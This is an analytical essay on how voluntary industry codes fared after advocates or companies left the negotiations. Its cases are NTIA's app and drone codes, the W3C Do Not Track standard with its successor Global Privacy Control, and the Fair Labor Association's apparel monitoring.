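NTIA's first privacy code is a useful comparison because advocates stayed to the end of the negotiations and some supported the result. It dealt with smartphone apps, whose long privacy policies are hard to read on a small screen. NTIA's *Short Form Notice Code of Conduct to Promote Transparency* (2013) set out a short notice describing the data an app collected and shared. It did not cover apps sold only to businesses for internal use or the phone's inherent functions.

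The notice had to list specific categories of data that the app collected, such as location, contacts, biometrics and the user's files, according to Hunton's *NTIA Multi-Stakeholder Process Yields Mobile App Transparency Code of Conduct*. It also had to provide a way to reach the full privacy policy, if there was one. These were disclosure rules, so an app could collect a user's entire address book and still comply if the notice disclosed this.

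The participants voted on the final draft of the mobile app code on 25 July 2013. Next TV's *Online Publishers Endorse NTIA Mobile App Code* reported that the Online Publishers Association voted for and strongly supported the draft, while Consumers Union gave it a more muted welcome. Verizon's *How the NTIA convened a multi-stakeholder group* described the outcome as a consensus. Critics disputed this, and one group complained that the vote had produced no clear consensus and that the small number of participants who drafted the code had "simply declared victory".

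John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, which later left the facial recognition talks, thought the app transparency code offered marginal improvements that companies could claim to support and then ignore. He pointed out that NTIA had chosen app transparency because it was supposed to be the simplest subject. He argued that if a year of talks on it could produce only a short notice, the country needed legislation.

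The early signs of adoption were better than for facial recognition. In February 2013, five months before the final draft, the software company Intuit announced that it planned to adopt the code. The head of NTIA called this "a major milestone" in *Assistant Secretary Strickling Issues Statement on Intuit’s Support of Draft Privacy Code* (2013). After the vote, the privacy certification company TRUSTe was working with AT&T, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Verizon to test the notices with consumers and developers. TrustArc's *What's Next for the NTIA Mobile App Transparency Code*, published under the company's later name, called the code an absolute win for consumers and developers. But TRUSTe had taken part in the talks and planned to offer its own version of the notice, so it had a commercial reason to praise the code.

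Intuit's plan came before the text was final, and testing a notice does not commit a company to using it. This evidence shows that large companies were interested, but not that they publicly committed to following the code.

### The drone practices of 2016

NTIA also convened the drone talks, which overlapped with the last year of the facial recognition talks and involved many of the same organisations. President Obama ordered the drone talks in a February 2015 memorandum on the domestic use of drones. The first meeting took place that August, less than two months after the advocates left the facial recognition talks. ACLU and EFF still took part, so they had not given up on NTIA altogether.

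NTIA's log of the drone talks, *Multistakeholder Process*, shows that the Center for Democracy & Technology had submitted a template by September 2015 and a discussion draft by October. The law firm Hogan Lovells marked up that draft, and NetChoice and a coalition of news organisations offered their own texts. The combined draft that went to the final meeting on 18 May 2016 lists the Center, Amazon, Google X and several trade groups. By contrast, the two drafts under discussion after the withdrawal from the facial recognition talks both came from trade associations.

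The final drone text is also voluntary. NTIA (2016) describes it as a set of practices that operators "could take" and may carry out in various ways. But its terms are more definite than those for facial recognition. Mondaq's *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Releases Voluntary Best Practices for Drones* lists what an operator's privacy policy should contain, including how the operator responds to requests from law enforcement. The facial recognition drafters had dropped a similar line. Under the drone text, operators should also make reasonable efforts to give prior notice. Next TV's *Journalists Get Drone Best Practices Carve-Out* reported that news organisations are exempt.

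The two most important provisions both refer to consent. Without consent or a "compelling need", a drone operator should avoid deliberately collecting data where it knows that a person reasonably expects privacy, and should avoid using a drone to collect data about individuals persistently and continuously. The second provision comes much closer to addressing tracking than anything in the facial recognition text, but it lets an operator rely on a compelling need instead of asking for consent.

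That alternative was too broad for ACLU, EFF and the digital rights group Access Now. Before the final meeting, they objected in a joint letter, published by ACLU, that the draft would let operators watch people continuously without consent, even in their homes. They wanted the document to reject this unless each person had expressly agreed. According to ACLU, the other participants rejected changes that would have allowed the three groups to endorse the text. Access Now called the result "riddled with loopholes", but accepted that it might improve privacy.

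Other advocates supported the drone code. NTIA's list of 21 supporters includes the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Future of Privacy Forum and New America's Open Technology Institute, alongside Amazon, Intel, NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce. The drone makers DJI and Yuneec are not on the list and joined a separate statement. The law firm Wiley noted in *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process* that participants declared a consensus although some declined to support the document.

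Future of Privacy Forum's *Multi-Stakeholder Group Finalizes Agreement on Best Practices for Drone Use* called the agreement a great boost for self-regulation. It was a better negotiating result than the following month's facial recognition text, but that does not show that it changed how anyone flew a drone. NTIA's list shows which organisations supported the document, but supporting a set of practices is a weaker commitment than publicly promising to follow them. Several supporters were trade associations or advocacy groups, and the list does not identify any operator that had made such a promise.

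### Kaminski's argument and the three codes

The law professor Margot Kaminski had studied all three sets of talks when she published her article on NTIA in 2016. She also supplied a set of state drone laws for the September 2015 meeting, according to NTIA's log. Kaminski traces the lack of a penalty default at NTIA to thin federal privacy law and limited enforcement. The gap was worst for new technologies, the subjects NTIA chose. NTIA said its role was to provide a forum and help the parties clarify their positions, without substituting its own judgment for theirs.

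She also argues that companies had a reason not to adopt a code, because publicly adopting one gave the FTC a promise it could enforce. As Wright summarises the argument, companies could also fear that the FTC would treat a finished code as the industry's standard and use it against firms that had never adopted it. A company might then prefer that no code be finished.

This fear had some basis. Wright describes a 2008 case in which the FTC accused Negotiated Data Solutions of unfair practices after the company went back on a licensing commitment connected with an Ethernet standard. The analogy is imperfect because that case involved an actual commitment, but it showed that the FTC was prepared to enforce what companies agreed in private standards bodies.

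Kaminski's point adds a term to the earlier calculation of when a company signs:

cost of the code + enforcement risk from signing < (chance of a law × cost of that law) + reputational value of signing.

In the original example, the code cost 10, and the company signed because avoiding a law and gaining reputation were together worth 12. Suppose that signing also creates a 10% chance of an FTC case costing 30. This adds an expected cost of 3, bringing the total to 13, so the company does not sign even though every advocate is still in the negotiations. Now suppose that the advocates leave and the companies weaken the code until it costs 6 and the expected cost of enforcement is 1. The benefits also fall to 7, so the company gains nothing by signing. These figures are again invented, but they show how a code can be very weak and still unattractive to adopt.

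| | Mobile apps, 2013 | Facial recognition, 2016 | Drones, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates | Stayed but divided | Nine left together | Stayed but divided |
| Main obligation | Give a short notice | Publish a policy and consider risks | Avoid intrusive collection without consent or a compelling need |
| Could agreeing remove a worse rule? | No | No | No, though some expected federal rules |
| Text completed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
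| Evidence of adoption | One company's plan, and tests by others | No adopter named | Supporters, but no public promises |

The evidence on adoption supports the argument. There is no clear evidence that companies publicly bound themselves to any of the three codes, although advocates supported two of them. The withdrawal is therefore unlikely to be the main reason companies did not adopt the facial recognition code. The mobile app code is the strongest example, because it required only a short notice and respected advocates supported it.

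Kaminski's argument holds up less well on participation. Even without a penalty default, companies and their associations attended all three sets of talks and finished a text each time. Their attendance does not refute the argument, because Kaminski was asking whether they would negotiate seriously and contribute their expertise, and an association may attend mainly to keep a code weak. But that explanation fits the drone talks less well, since the participants worked from an advocacy group's draft and accepted some limits on collection.

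Drone companies may have had more to fear. Several states had drone laws or pending bills, and NTIA's participants compiled lists of them. eWeek's *'Voluntary' NTIA Drone Best Practices Likely to Shape Federal Law* predicted that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would soon make the voluntary practices binding. But according to a filing by the News Media Coalition (2022), the FAA had determined that the general public's privacy was outside the scope of its drone rulemaking, including its main rule for small drones. Although the coalition had supported the 2016 text and had an interest in avoiding stricter rules, it was quoting an existing determination. Any threat of federal privacy rules was therefore weak, but companies that shared eWeek's expectation might still have responded to it.

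Public acceptance is another explanation. According to the drone text, people may be apprehensive about the devices, and a company that wants to fly them over houses needs residents to tolerate them. A shop, by contrast, can add facial recognition to cameras its customers already ignore. The presence of a civil society group among the drafters probably also mattered, but the three cases differ in too many ways to separate its effect from that of the industry's own interest in reassuring the public. The cases are also not an independent test of Kaminski's theory, since she developed it from the same talks.

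Even a law as severe as the one in Illinois doesn't press companies to negotiate a code if it still binds them after they agree to one. Wright proposes that Congress create that pressure by authorising the FTC to regulate facial recognition and run the negotiations. Companies that followed an approved code would receive a safe harbour, meaning protection from some enforcement. Signing would then reduce a company's legal risk instead of adding to it.

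The FTC would struggle to apply such pressure without new powers. Kaminski suggests it could threaten enforcement more visibly, but she also sees a paradox. A regulator has trouble proving that conduct is unfair in an industry with no settled standards, and new industries lack them.

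## The Do Not Track standard, 2011 to 2019

Do Not Track was a proposed browser setting that would let people ask companies not to follow their activity from one website to another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, ran the negotiations over what the request should mean. In 2013, each side lost an important participant within seven weeks. The privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer resigned at the end of July, and the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, left in September. The remaining participants finished the texts, but too few websites adopted them for W3C to make them a standard.

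### How the signal works

A web page usually contains material from several companies. When someone opens a news article, the browser requests the text from the newspaper and advertisements from firms the reader may never have heard of. A firm that supplies thousands of sites can store a cookie, a small file with a unique number, in the browser and use it to recognise the reader on each site. Over time, the firm builds a record of what that person reads.

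Fielding and Singer (2019), in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, describe the signal as a short line, the DNT header, that the browser adds to each request only if the user has made a choice. A value of 1 means that the user prefers not to be tracked, and 0 means that the user allows it. The website can reply with a code reporting, for example, that it does not track, that it has the user's consent or that it is disregarding the signal.

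This exchange does not block tracking. The server receives everything it received before, plus a request, and Fielding and Singer's specification does not require it to comply. W3C therefore needed a second document to define what a company should do when it received the signal, and most of the conflict was about this compliance document.

### The working group and its rules

Do Not Track began in 2007, when ten consumer groups asked the FTC for a national list modelled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. The proposal gained little support until July 2010, when the FTC's chairman called for an industry-led version at a Senate hearing. Browser makers began adding a Do Not Track setting, and W3C's working group first met in September 2011. At a White House event in February 2012, the DAA said it expected to build browser signals into its privacy programme within nine months, according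 to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013).

W3C groups decide by consensus, and the chairs judge whether a group has reached it. Consensus does not require unanimity, and majority votes are a last resort. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes 2014) reports, based on interviews, that participants did not know whose agreement was necessary. Mayer recalled that the chairs at first wanted agreement from at least the companies that tracked users, the browser makers and the people speaking for users. At an early workshop, participants hummed to show their support for different definitions of tracking. Later the group sometimes counted "+1" and "-1" responses online, which looked more like majority voting.

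W3C membership cost more than $68,000 for a large company, $7,900 for most other organisations, including large non-profits, and $2,250 for the smallest. W3C let a few "invited experts", including several privacy advocates, take part without paying, but they still had to give their time, while industry lawyers attended as part of their jobs. By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes long.

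The DAA attended alongside four of its constituent associations and several of their corporate members. Mayer thought the advertisers had packed the group mainly to make it harder to reach any agreement they disliked. But the fees also kept out small advertising firms, and some industry participants complained that a few multinationals dominated the talks.

### Collection or targeting

Advocates and the FTC wanted a company that received a Do Not Track signal to stop collecting the person's browsing record. Many advertisers wanted to keep collecting it and give up only its use in choosing advertisements. Participants called these positions "Do Not Collect" and "Do Not Target".

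In June 2012, EFF, Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and Stanford researchers proposed a compromise. Companies could aim advertisements at groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests, using a cookie that carried too little information to identify anyone. A site with a million visitors could divide them into at most 976 groups, enough to show car advertisements to people interested in cars but not to single out one of them. According to W3C's memorandum, the advertisers were open to targeting groups but would not give up unique cookies.

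The participants also disagreed about facts, and W3C had no procedure for settling such disputes. Advertising representatives said they had to keep detailed records for a year to prove advertisements had run, and for up to seven years under accounting law. The president of the council behind the one-year rule then told the group that the council had waived the rule when companies asked it to for privacy reasons. Shane Wiley of Yahoo argued that replacing an identifier with a scrambled code was enough to separate data from a real person. Mayer and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten replied that the data was still personal if someone could reverse the process.

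### Microsoft's default setting

On 31 May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. In June the working group agreed that browsers should not do this, but Microsoft kept the setting. In August it said that Windows 8 would switch the signal on for anyone who chose the "express" installation, and that users would see a notice of this on the installation screen.

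The DAA's general counsel objected that the industry supported choices made by consumers, not by technology companies. In September, Roy Fielding, an Adobe scientist and an editor of the specification, supplied a change that made Apache, the most widely used web server software, ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Mozilla had refused to turn the signal on by default because the choice would then be Mozilla's, not the user's.

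Fairfield (2013), in *Do-Not-Track as Default*, defends Microsoft's decision to turn Do Not Track on by default. People accept tracking by doing nothing but have to find a setting to refuse it. Since most people never change their settings, he argues, only a default would protect them. He is right about the unequal treatment, but a default protects people only if companies obey it, and no law required them to.

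The default also made Do Not Track more expensive for companies to honour. In the earlier worked example, avoiding a law and gaining reputation were together worth 12 to a company. Suppose that honouring the signal costs the company 0.5 for each percentage point of users who send it. The company then gains by cooperating only if fewer than 24% of users send the signal. At 10% the cost is 5, and at 50% it is 25. These figures are invented, but industry representatives reasoned in the same way. In July 2013 Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau told the group that 20–25% of his members' users were sending the signal and that he expected nearly 50% soon. He said it was "no longer tenable" to treat the signal as an opt-out from targeted advertising, as the industry had earlier offered.

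### Two departures in seven weeks

The law professor Peter Swire, who had become co-chair in November 2012, tried to force a decision by producing a single draft in June 2013. The DAA submitted a rival text under which its companies would turn a person's browsing into interest scores, such as one for "vacation in Hawaii", and store these apart from the browsing history. The companies would generally still use a unique cookie to update the scores. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) described the proposal as a response to the growing number of people sending the signal. On 15 July the co-chairs rejected the DAA's text and kept the June draft as the basis for further work.

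Mayer sent his resignation on 30 July, effective the next day. AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To 'Do Not Track' Working Group* printed his letter. He wrote that the DAA's proposal did little to protect privacy, and that the June draft had drawn objections from many sides and left at least 23 issues open. He said the group had no credible timetable or clear rules for making decisions, and had missed deadlines in January, April, June and October 2012. He saw no point in spending more time on it.

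Mayer also had an alternative to Do Not Track that did not require advertisers' consent. He had written a Firefox patch that blocked certain cookies, and Mozilla was testing it for a future version. He now turned to the Cookie Clearinghouse, a project of Mozilla and a Stanford centre to list which sites browsers should allow to set cookies.

Few advocates followed Mayer out of the working group. EFF's Lee Tien shared his frustration and thought W3C should have been willing to admit failure. But another participant, in *Re: Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013), told Mayer that this was not the time to leave. Swire left in August to join a presidential review of intelligence agencies.

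The DAA withdrew on 17 September. In its letter, which appears in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*, it complained that after two years the group had not defined tracking, the harm it wanted to prevent or the effect of a user's choice. It accused Swire of discarding W3C's procedure and rejecting the DAA's ideas "out of hand". It also quoted Mayer's resignation as evidence that all sides had lost confidence. The DAA said it would run its own talks on browser signals.

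Swire answered that the group had spent more time on the DAA's text than on any other proposed change, and that people who lose on substance often blame procedure. The record supports him on the DAA's motives, because it left two months after the co-chairs rejected its text, and Zaneis had already explained why the industry no longer wanted the original bargain. Its complaints about procedure were still fair, since Mayer had made some of them too. Swire also admitted that he saw no route to a standard that both sides would actively support.

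Two of the DAA's member associations, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and the Network Advertising Initiative, appear to have stayed in the group when the DAA left. A discussion on the group's mailing list the next day had the subject line "why IAB/NAI/ staying". The Center for Digital Democracy said it would stay as long as it could help improve the outcome.

### What participants said went wrong

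Tene and Hughes report that everyone they interviewed considered Microsoft's default a cataclysmic event for the group. One participant said it had destroyed trust, because Microsoft had spent a year in talks that assumed the signal would be off by default. Tene and Hughes also blame weak chairs, unclear representation and the repeated reopening of old issues. Companies could stall without consequence because no regulation was set to take effect if the talks failed. The privacy advocate Alexander Hanff went further, saying the industry benefited most if the talks produced no result, since tracking could continue in the meantime.

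The study rests on only six interviews, two of them anonymous. Two of the named interviewees, John Verdi of NTIA and Joanne McNabb of the California attorney general's office, came from other agencies' processes. The study names no industry participant and quotes Mayer, who had already resigned, far more than anyone else. It appeared in 2014, while the group was still working. The interviews are good evidence of how some participants experienced the talks, but they cannot show which failing caused the result.

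The unanimous verdict on Microsoft should be read with particular care. Tene and Hughes write that the group would have been in relatively good shape without outside disruptions, but by Mayer's account it had missed its first two deadlines before Microsoft's announcement. Mayer also told them that outside shocks sometimes helped. Advocates made concessions when Microsoft's default threatened the talks, and advertisers hinted at concessions when browser makers began to take technical measures against tracking. Each side gave ground when its alternative to an agreement became worse, as the theory of fallbacks predicts.

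### A finished text without users

W3C named new chairs the day after the DAA left. The final compliance document lists Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Carl Cargill of Adobe among the co-chairs, so both civil society and industry still helped run the group. In August 2015, the technical specification became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites companies to implement a text. The compliance document followed in April 2016.

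*Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules much closer to the advocates' position than to the DAA's. It defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where it arose. A newspaper that receives the signal may still record what its own readers do, but may not pass the information to advertisers who are barred from collecting it. An advertising firm on the newspaper's page may collect data only with consent, for a few permitted uses, or if the data can never again identify anyone.

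| Subject | EFF, Mozilla and Stanford, 2012 | DAA, July 2013 | Final text, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a person's reading across sites | Limited | Continues | Barred, with exceptions |
| Unique identifiers | Replaced by groups of at least 1,024 | Kept | Only for permitted uses, and only if no reasonable alternative exists |
| Advertisements based on past browsing | Aimed at groups | Based on interest scores | Only with consent or permanently de-identified data |

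The permitted uses are billing and auditing, security, fixing errors, and limiting how often someone sees an advertisement. The final text omits an exception for market research, which the DAA had also wanted. A company that ignored the signal would have to say so and give its reasons in its privacy policy. The advertisers prevailed on one point. Fielding and Singer require browsers to leave the signal off unless the user chooses otherwise, although choosing a browser designed for privacy can count as a choice.

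Microsoft stopped turning Do Not Track on by default in 2015, but this did not bring the advertising industry back. Yahoo had stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and Twitter, one of the best-known companies that still did, stopped in 2017. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reported that all the major browsers, by contrast, could send the signal. The W3C group spent its last two years trying to adapt the system to European law, which often requires consent for tracking, but found too little interest.

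W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", according to the closing notice (Jia, 2019). The group's members had drafted a statement blaming W3C's membership for not implementing the standard, but Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, suggested attributing the failure to websites instead. W3C republished both documents as notes, which are not standards. In the compliance document, the web address that companies had to send to claim compliance still had Xs in place of the date.

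### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020 a coalition of privacy groups, publishers and browser makers launched a similar signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC). The browser again adds a header with the value 1 to each request, but California law gives this header legal force. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets residents tell a business not to sell their personal information, and a later amendment extended this right to sharing information for advertising based on activity across sites. State regulations require businesses covered by the law to treat a signal such as GPC as a valid opt-out.

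A 2013 California law had required websites only to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. By contrast, in August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had not processed opt-outs sent through GPC.

By 2026 about a dozen states required businesses to honour opt-out signals. Colorado's law revived the argument about defaults by requiring a signal to represent the user's own choice rather than a default setting. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offered Global Privacy Control (GPC), but Chrome and Safari had not built it in when California passed another law in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, that law will require browsers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal, which California already requires businesses to honour.

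Global Privacy Control is narrower than the final Do Not Track text. It restricts the sale and sharing of data, but a business can still collect data for its own use. Companies nevertheless have a stronger reason to comply with it.

### The advocate's exit and the industry's

The DAA's departure did more damage than Mayer's because its members included companies that would have had to act on the signal. Mayer's departure also left civil society represented, with three privacy advocates still among the invited experts in early 2014. With the DAA gone and most advocates still involved, W3C produced a final text that kept strict limits on collection, but hardly anyone used it. NTIA's facial recognition text, by contrast, lost several protections after the privacy groups left those talks together.

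The effect of the DAA's exit can be overstated, since its members could have stayed in the group and ignored the standard anyway. This had already happened with P3P, a 2002 W3C standard for privacy policies that browsers could read automatically. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites posted false policies to get around its cookie blocking. The industry had largely lost its willingness to comply with Do Not Track by July 2013, before either departure. The DAA's letter made this public, and its exit removed the main body that might have negotiated a new bargain.

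Mayer's resignation probably had a smaller effect, although it helped the DAA present its own exit as a shared judgement. The DAA had lost the July decision two weeks before he resigned and would have had good reason to leave even if he had stayed. He might have improved the compliance document further, but he could not have made advertisers adopt it.

When companies withdraw from negotiations over a voluntary code, the main risk is that they won't adopt it, whereas the withdrawal of civil society groups threatens the code's legitimacy and the strength of its rules. Companies can undermine a code by refusing to adopt it only while compliance is optional. An advertising firm covered by California's law, for example, must honor Global Privacy Control (GPC) even if it leaves a working group.

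## The apparel industry code and the Fair Labor Association, from 1996

The Fair Labor Association (FLA) monitors working conditions in factories that supply clothing and shoe brands. It began in 1999 without the trade unions that had helped negotiate its code, because they considered its rules too weak. Companies joined anyway, and the FLA was still operating in 2026. It therefore provides a much longer record of what happens after the most demanding participants leave than the NTIA codes or Do Not Track do.

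### The Apparel Industry Partnership

In 1996 the public learned that sweatshops had made clothes sold under the name of Kathie Lee Gifford, a television host. The Clinton administration then convened the Apparel Industry Partnership, which brought together two unions, several human rights, consumer and religious groups, and companies such as Nike, Reebok and Liz Claiborne. The Justice Department agreed not to treat the members' joint work on labour standards as an antitrust problem, according to The Journal of Commerce's *Labor Standards To Get Broad Input* (1996). One campaigner quoted in Multinational Monitor's *Sweating a Labor Rights Deal* (1998) thought manufacturers feared that anger about sweatshops would also weaken public support for free trade.

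The Partnership published a workplace code in April 1997. It banned forced and child labour, normally limited the working week to 60 hours, and required employers to respect workers' right to form unions and bargain collectively. The members still had to decide how to check compliance, and those talks stalled in the spring of 1998. The church news service UMNS reported in *Partnership agreement falters on wage issue* (1998) that nine of the 18 members then reached a deal in informal conversations that excluded the garment workers' union UNITE and other critics.

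The deal, which created the FLA, became public on 3 November 1998. In his *Statement on the Agreement on Fighting Sweatshop Practices* (1998), President Clinton applauded labour unions, among others, although neither union in the Partnership had signed the deal.

### Why the unions and the Interfaith Center refused

UNITE, the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious investors, declined to join. UNITE listed what it called "fatal flaws" in the deal. The founding text, the Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association, Charter Document* (1998), confirms UNITE's main complaints.

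The code required employers to pay the local minimum wage or the prevailing industry wage, whichever was higher. UNITE and ICCR wanted a living wage, one that covers a worker's basic needs, but the agreement provided only for a government study of wages. ICCR's negotiator, the Methodist pastor David Schilling, said that even a clean, well-monitored factory was a sweatshop if it did not pay a living wage.

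The clause on unions was hard to apply in countries such as China, where the law does not allow independent ones. Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, describes this dispute partly from a union participant's account. Labour wanted to warn governments that there could be consequences if they took no steps to respect workers' rights. The companies threatened to leave if the proposal went ahead, and it failed. The final agreement asked companies to use factory owners who would "not affirmatively seek the assistance of state authorities" to stop workers organising. UNITE remarked that an owner could presumably let the army in but not call it. (Anner dates the unions' departure to April 1997, but reports from the time place their refusal in November 1998.)

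The charter also let each company choose and pay the firms that monitored it, provided the FLA had accredited them. The company proposed which factories to inspect, and the FLA's director would normally accept the list if it reflected the main risks. Monitors had to visit at least 30% of a company's factories during the first two or three years and then normally 10% a year. The FLA could lower the annual figure to 5%, which explains UNITE's complaint that the rules excluded up to 95% of factories from inspection. This was true in any one year, although monitors could visit other factories the next.

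Schilling argued more convincingly that workers were less likely to confide in a monitor they associated with the company. The charter banned fees that depended on the findings, but a monitor who hoped to be hired again still had a reason not to upset the client.

Some of those who refused were less hostile than others. In a press report reposted by Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (1998), a representative of the retail workers' union called the agreement the best of its kind she had seen and said the door was "not closed" to labour. ICCR still considered itself a member of the Partnership and intended to work for a stronger agreement.

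### The case for staying

Four civil society groups signed the deal: the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, the National Consumers League, the Robert F. Kennedy Memorial Center for Human Rights and the International Labor Rights Fund. The International Labor Rights Fund (1998) reported that its board approved the deal in a very close vote, with the union representatives opposed. The majority wanted someone inside the FLA to speak for labour and hoped the unions would reconsider if it succeeded. The board's president, the former labour secretary Ray Marshall, urged members "not to let the perfect be the enemy of the good".

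Pharis Harvey, director of the International Labor Rights Fund, argued that the FLA would give society a role in improving factories where neither the law nor union agreements worked. He also asked that the groups that had refused to take part keep criticising it from outside.

The charter created a board with six company seats, six seats for labour and civil society, and a chair. A change to the code or the monitoring rules needed two-thirds of each side, or four votes out of six, so any three representatives on either side could block it. If the two unions and ICCR had taken three of the labour and civil society seats, they could have stopped the FLA from weakening its rules. But they could not have added a living wage without four company votes, and the companies had just refused one, so a veto over changes was of little use to groups that objected to the original text.

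### A rival backed by universities

American universities license their names and logos to clothing brands, and they can let those contracts lapse if a brand's suppliers mistreat workers. Students used this to pressure the industry. United Students Against Sweatshops started the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) as an alternative to the FLA, with support from the unions that had refused to join the FLA. The minutes of the WRC's founding conference in April 2000 list Schilling among the speakers (Worker Rights Consortium, 2000).

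*Monitoring Factories Around the Globe* (Carroll and Chang, 2008) notes that the WRC's board represented students, universities and labour groups but no companies. The students also had a practical complaint about the FLA, which had not yet begun full monitoring. In February 2000 its director expected this to begin by the following year, according to *Students Stage Sweatshop Protests at Colleges* in The Harvard Crimson.

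The FLA also recruited universities, and had more than 170 by April 2002. A university could belong to both bodies and compare their work. The table shows how their methods differed. It draws mainly on the charter and *Codes Update Number 10* (2002), a memo from the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labour rights group.

| | FLA, 1998 charter | FLA, after April 2002 | WRC |
|---|---|---|---|
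| Who picks the factories | The company, subject to changes by the FLA | The FLA, by random sampling | The WRC, often after a complaint |
| Who hires the inspectors | The company | The FLA | The WRC |
| What the public sees | A report on each company | Findings for each inspection, without the factory's name | Investigation reports that name the factory |
| What it certifies | Brands | Brands | Nothing |

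Inspecting a random sample of factories can show how common a problem is, but a short visit may miss months of intimidation. An investigation prompted by a complaint is more likely to uncover it, but reveals little about factories where nobody dares to complain. In 2002, for example, the Worker Rights Consortium sent six labour and safety specialists to PT Dada, an Indonesian factory that made university clothing. They reported retaliation against union members and excessive heat, and asked the brands to share the cost of repairs and keep placing orders.

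The two bodies sometimes cooperated. That March the WRC's Scott Nova observed an FLA investigation of union rights at a cap factory in the Dominican Republic. Nike had filed the complaint, and Reebok and adidas had joined it.

The FLA also competed with a less demanding programme, Worldwide Responsible Apparel Production (WRAP), which the manufacturers' trade association created to certify factories against minimum standards. The Maquila Solidarity Network (2002) described WRAP as the programme of choice for large US manufacturers. WRAP gave companies an alternative if they found the FLA too strict, as the WRC did for dissatisfied universities.

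### Which demands the FLA later accepted

On 9 April 2002, the FLA's board largely conceded the unions' argument about monitors. The FLA itself would now select the factories, hire the inspectors and send them unannounced. It would publish the findings and what the company had done about them. Bama Athreya of the International Labor Rights Fund said the changes addressed two of the Fund's major criticisms. By then the Fund no longer had a formal seat on the board, though Harvey still sat there as an individual.

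Several things probably contributed to this change. The WRC had been offering universities a more independent method for two years. The Lawyers Committee, which had stayed in the FLA, reportedly wrote the proposal to publish findings. The FLA also had a new director, Auret van Heerden, who had come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Competition from the WRC gave the board a reason to act, and the advocates inside the FLA could put a proposal to a vote. The change supports Harvey's view that the FLA needed critics on both sides, although it doesn't establish how much each contributed.

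The reform made inspections more independent but covered fewer factories. According to Anner, the FLA inspected about 3% of its members' suppliers each year, less than the 5% minimum that UNITE had attacked in 1998. Companies still provided much of the money, but through membership dues instead of direct contracts with monitors. In 2010 dues made up $3.7 million of the FLA's $4.35 million income, and about two-thirds of the dues came from companies.

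The FLA was slower to change its rules on pay, and changed them less. In 2011 it added to its code a worker's right to compensation that meets basic needs and leaves some discretionary income. But the minimum that employers had to pay hardly changed. The *FLA Workplace Code of Conduct and Compliance Benchmarks* (2020) still requires them to pay the minimum or prevailing wage, whichever is higher. If this does not cover basic needs, they must work with the FLA on actions that "seek to progressively realize" adequate pay. The clause sets no deadline, so an employer can comply while its workers remain poor.

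The Fair Labor Association's *2020 Fair Compensation Strategy* (2020) dates the first work plan for the new clause to 2015, four years after the code changed. The plan led mainly to better measurement. According to the UN Global Compact's *Country Net Wage Analysis*, FLA members must collect wage data from a representative sample of suppliers and can compare it with living wage estimates. Apparel Views' *Increased workers wages in China and Vietnam according to new report* cited an average real wage increase of 39% over five years and credited the FLA's tools. Without a comparison with factories outside the programme, the figure does not show how much the tools contributed.

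The Fair Labor Association's *FLA board of directors approves implementing fair compensation work plan* justified the work on pay by pointing to a worldwide wage crisis and to the link between low pay and excessive hours. Students and labour groups had also kept campaigning on pay. Carnegie Council's *Speaking with a Unified Voice* (2000) reported a consensus at the University of Wisconsin–Madison by autumn 2000 that a living wage could be calculated. In October 2009 Lynda Yanz of the Maquila Solidarity Network joined the FLA's board. Her arrival and the campaigns are plausible influences on the 2011 clause, but it is hard to trace the clause to the unions' refusal to sign thirteen years earlier.

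The FLA did not adopt the unions' proposal to put pressure on governments that restrict union rights. Meanwhile, China and Vietnam's share of the workers in its members' supplier factories grew from 47% in 2005 to 55% in 2010. In 2008, FLA auditors acknowledged that every factory in Vietnam failed the code's standard on union rights because of Vietnamese law. Their remedy was to let workers join health and safety committees. In 2012, the FLA told Foxconn, which makes Apple products in China, to keep managers out of union elections, but Chinese law still required every union to belong to the official organisation.

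### Anner's study of the audits

Mark Anner, a labour researcher at Pennsylvania State University, tested whether FLA inspections paid less attention to union rights than to other parts of the code. He expected brands to support checks on wages and safety, because scandals about these damage their reputations, but to be less willing to support checks on union rights, because strong unions can strike and raise costs. He coded all 805 factory audits that the FLA published for 2002 to 2010, which recorded 14,401 violations.

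Health and safety accounted for 40% of the violations, and wages, benefits and hours for 31%. Only 5%, or roughly 720 violations, concerned union rights, which is fewer than one per factory. Yet union rights made up 32% of the violations in the 19 cases that the FLA investigated after outside complaints.

To test whether the low share meant that these factories respected union rights, Anner compared the FLA's results with two expert ratings of labour rights by country. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but the FLA's results had correlations of only 0.16 and 0.31 with them. Both ratings placed Guatemala among the worst offenders, but the FLA's audits had found no violations of union rights there.

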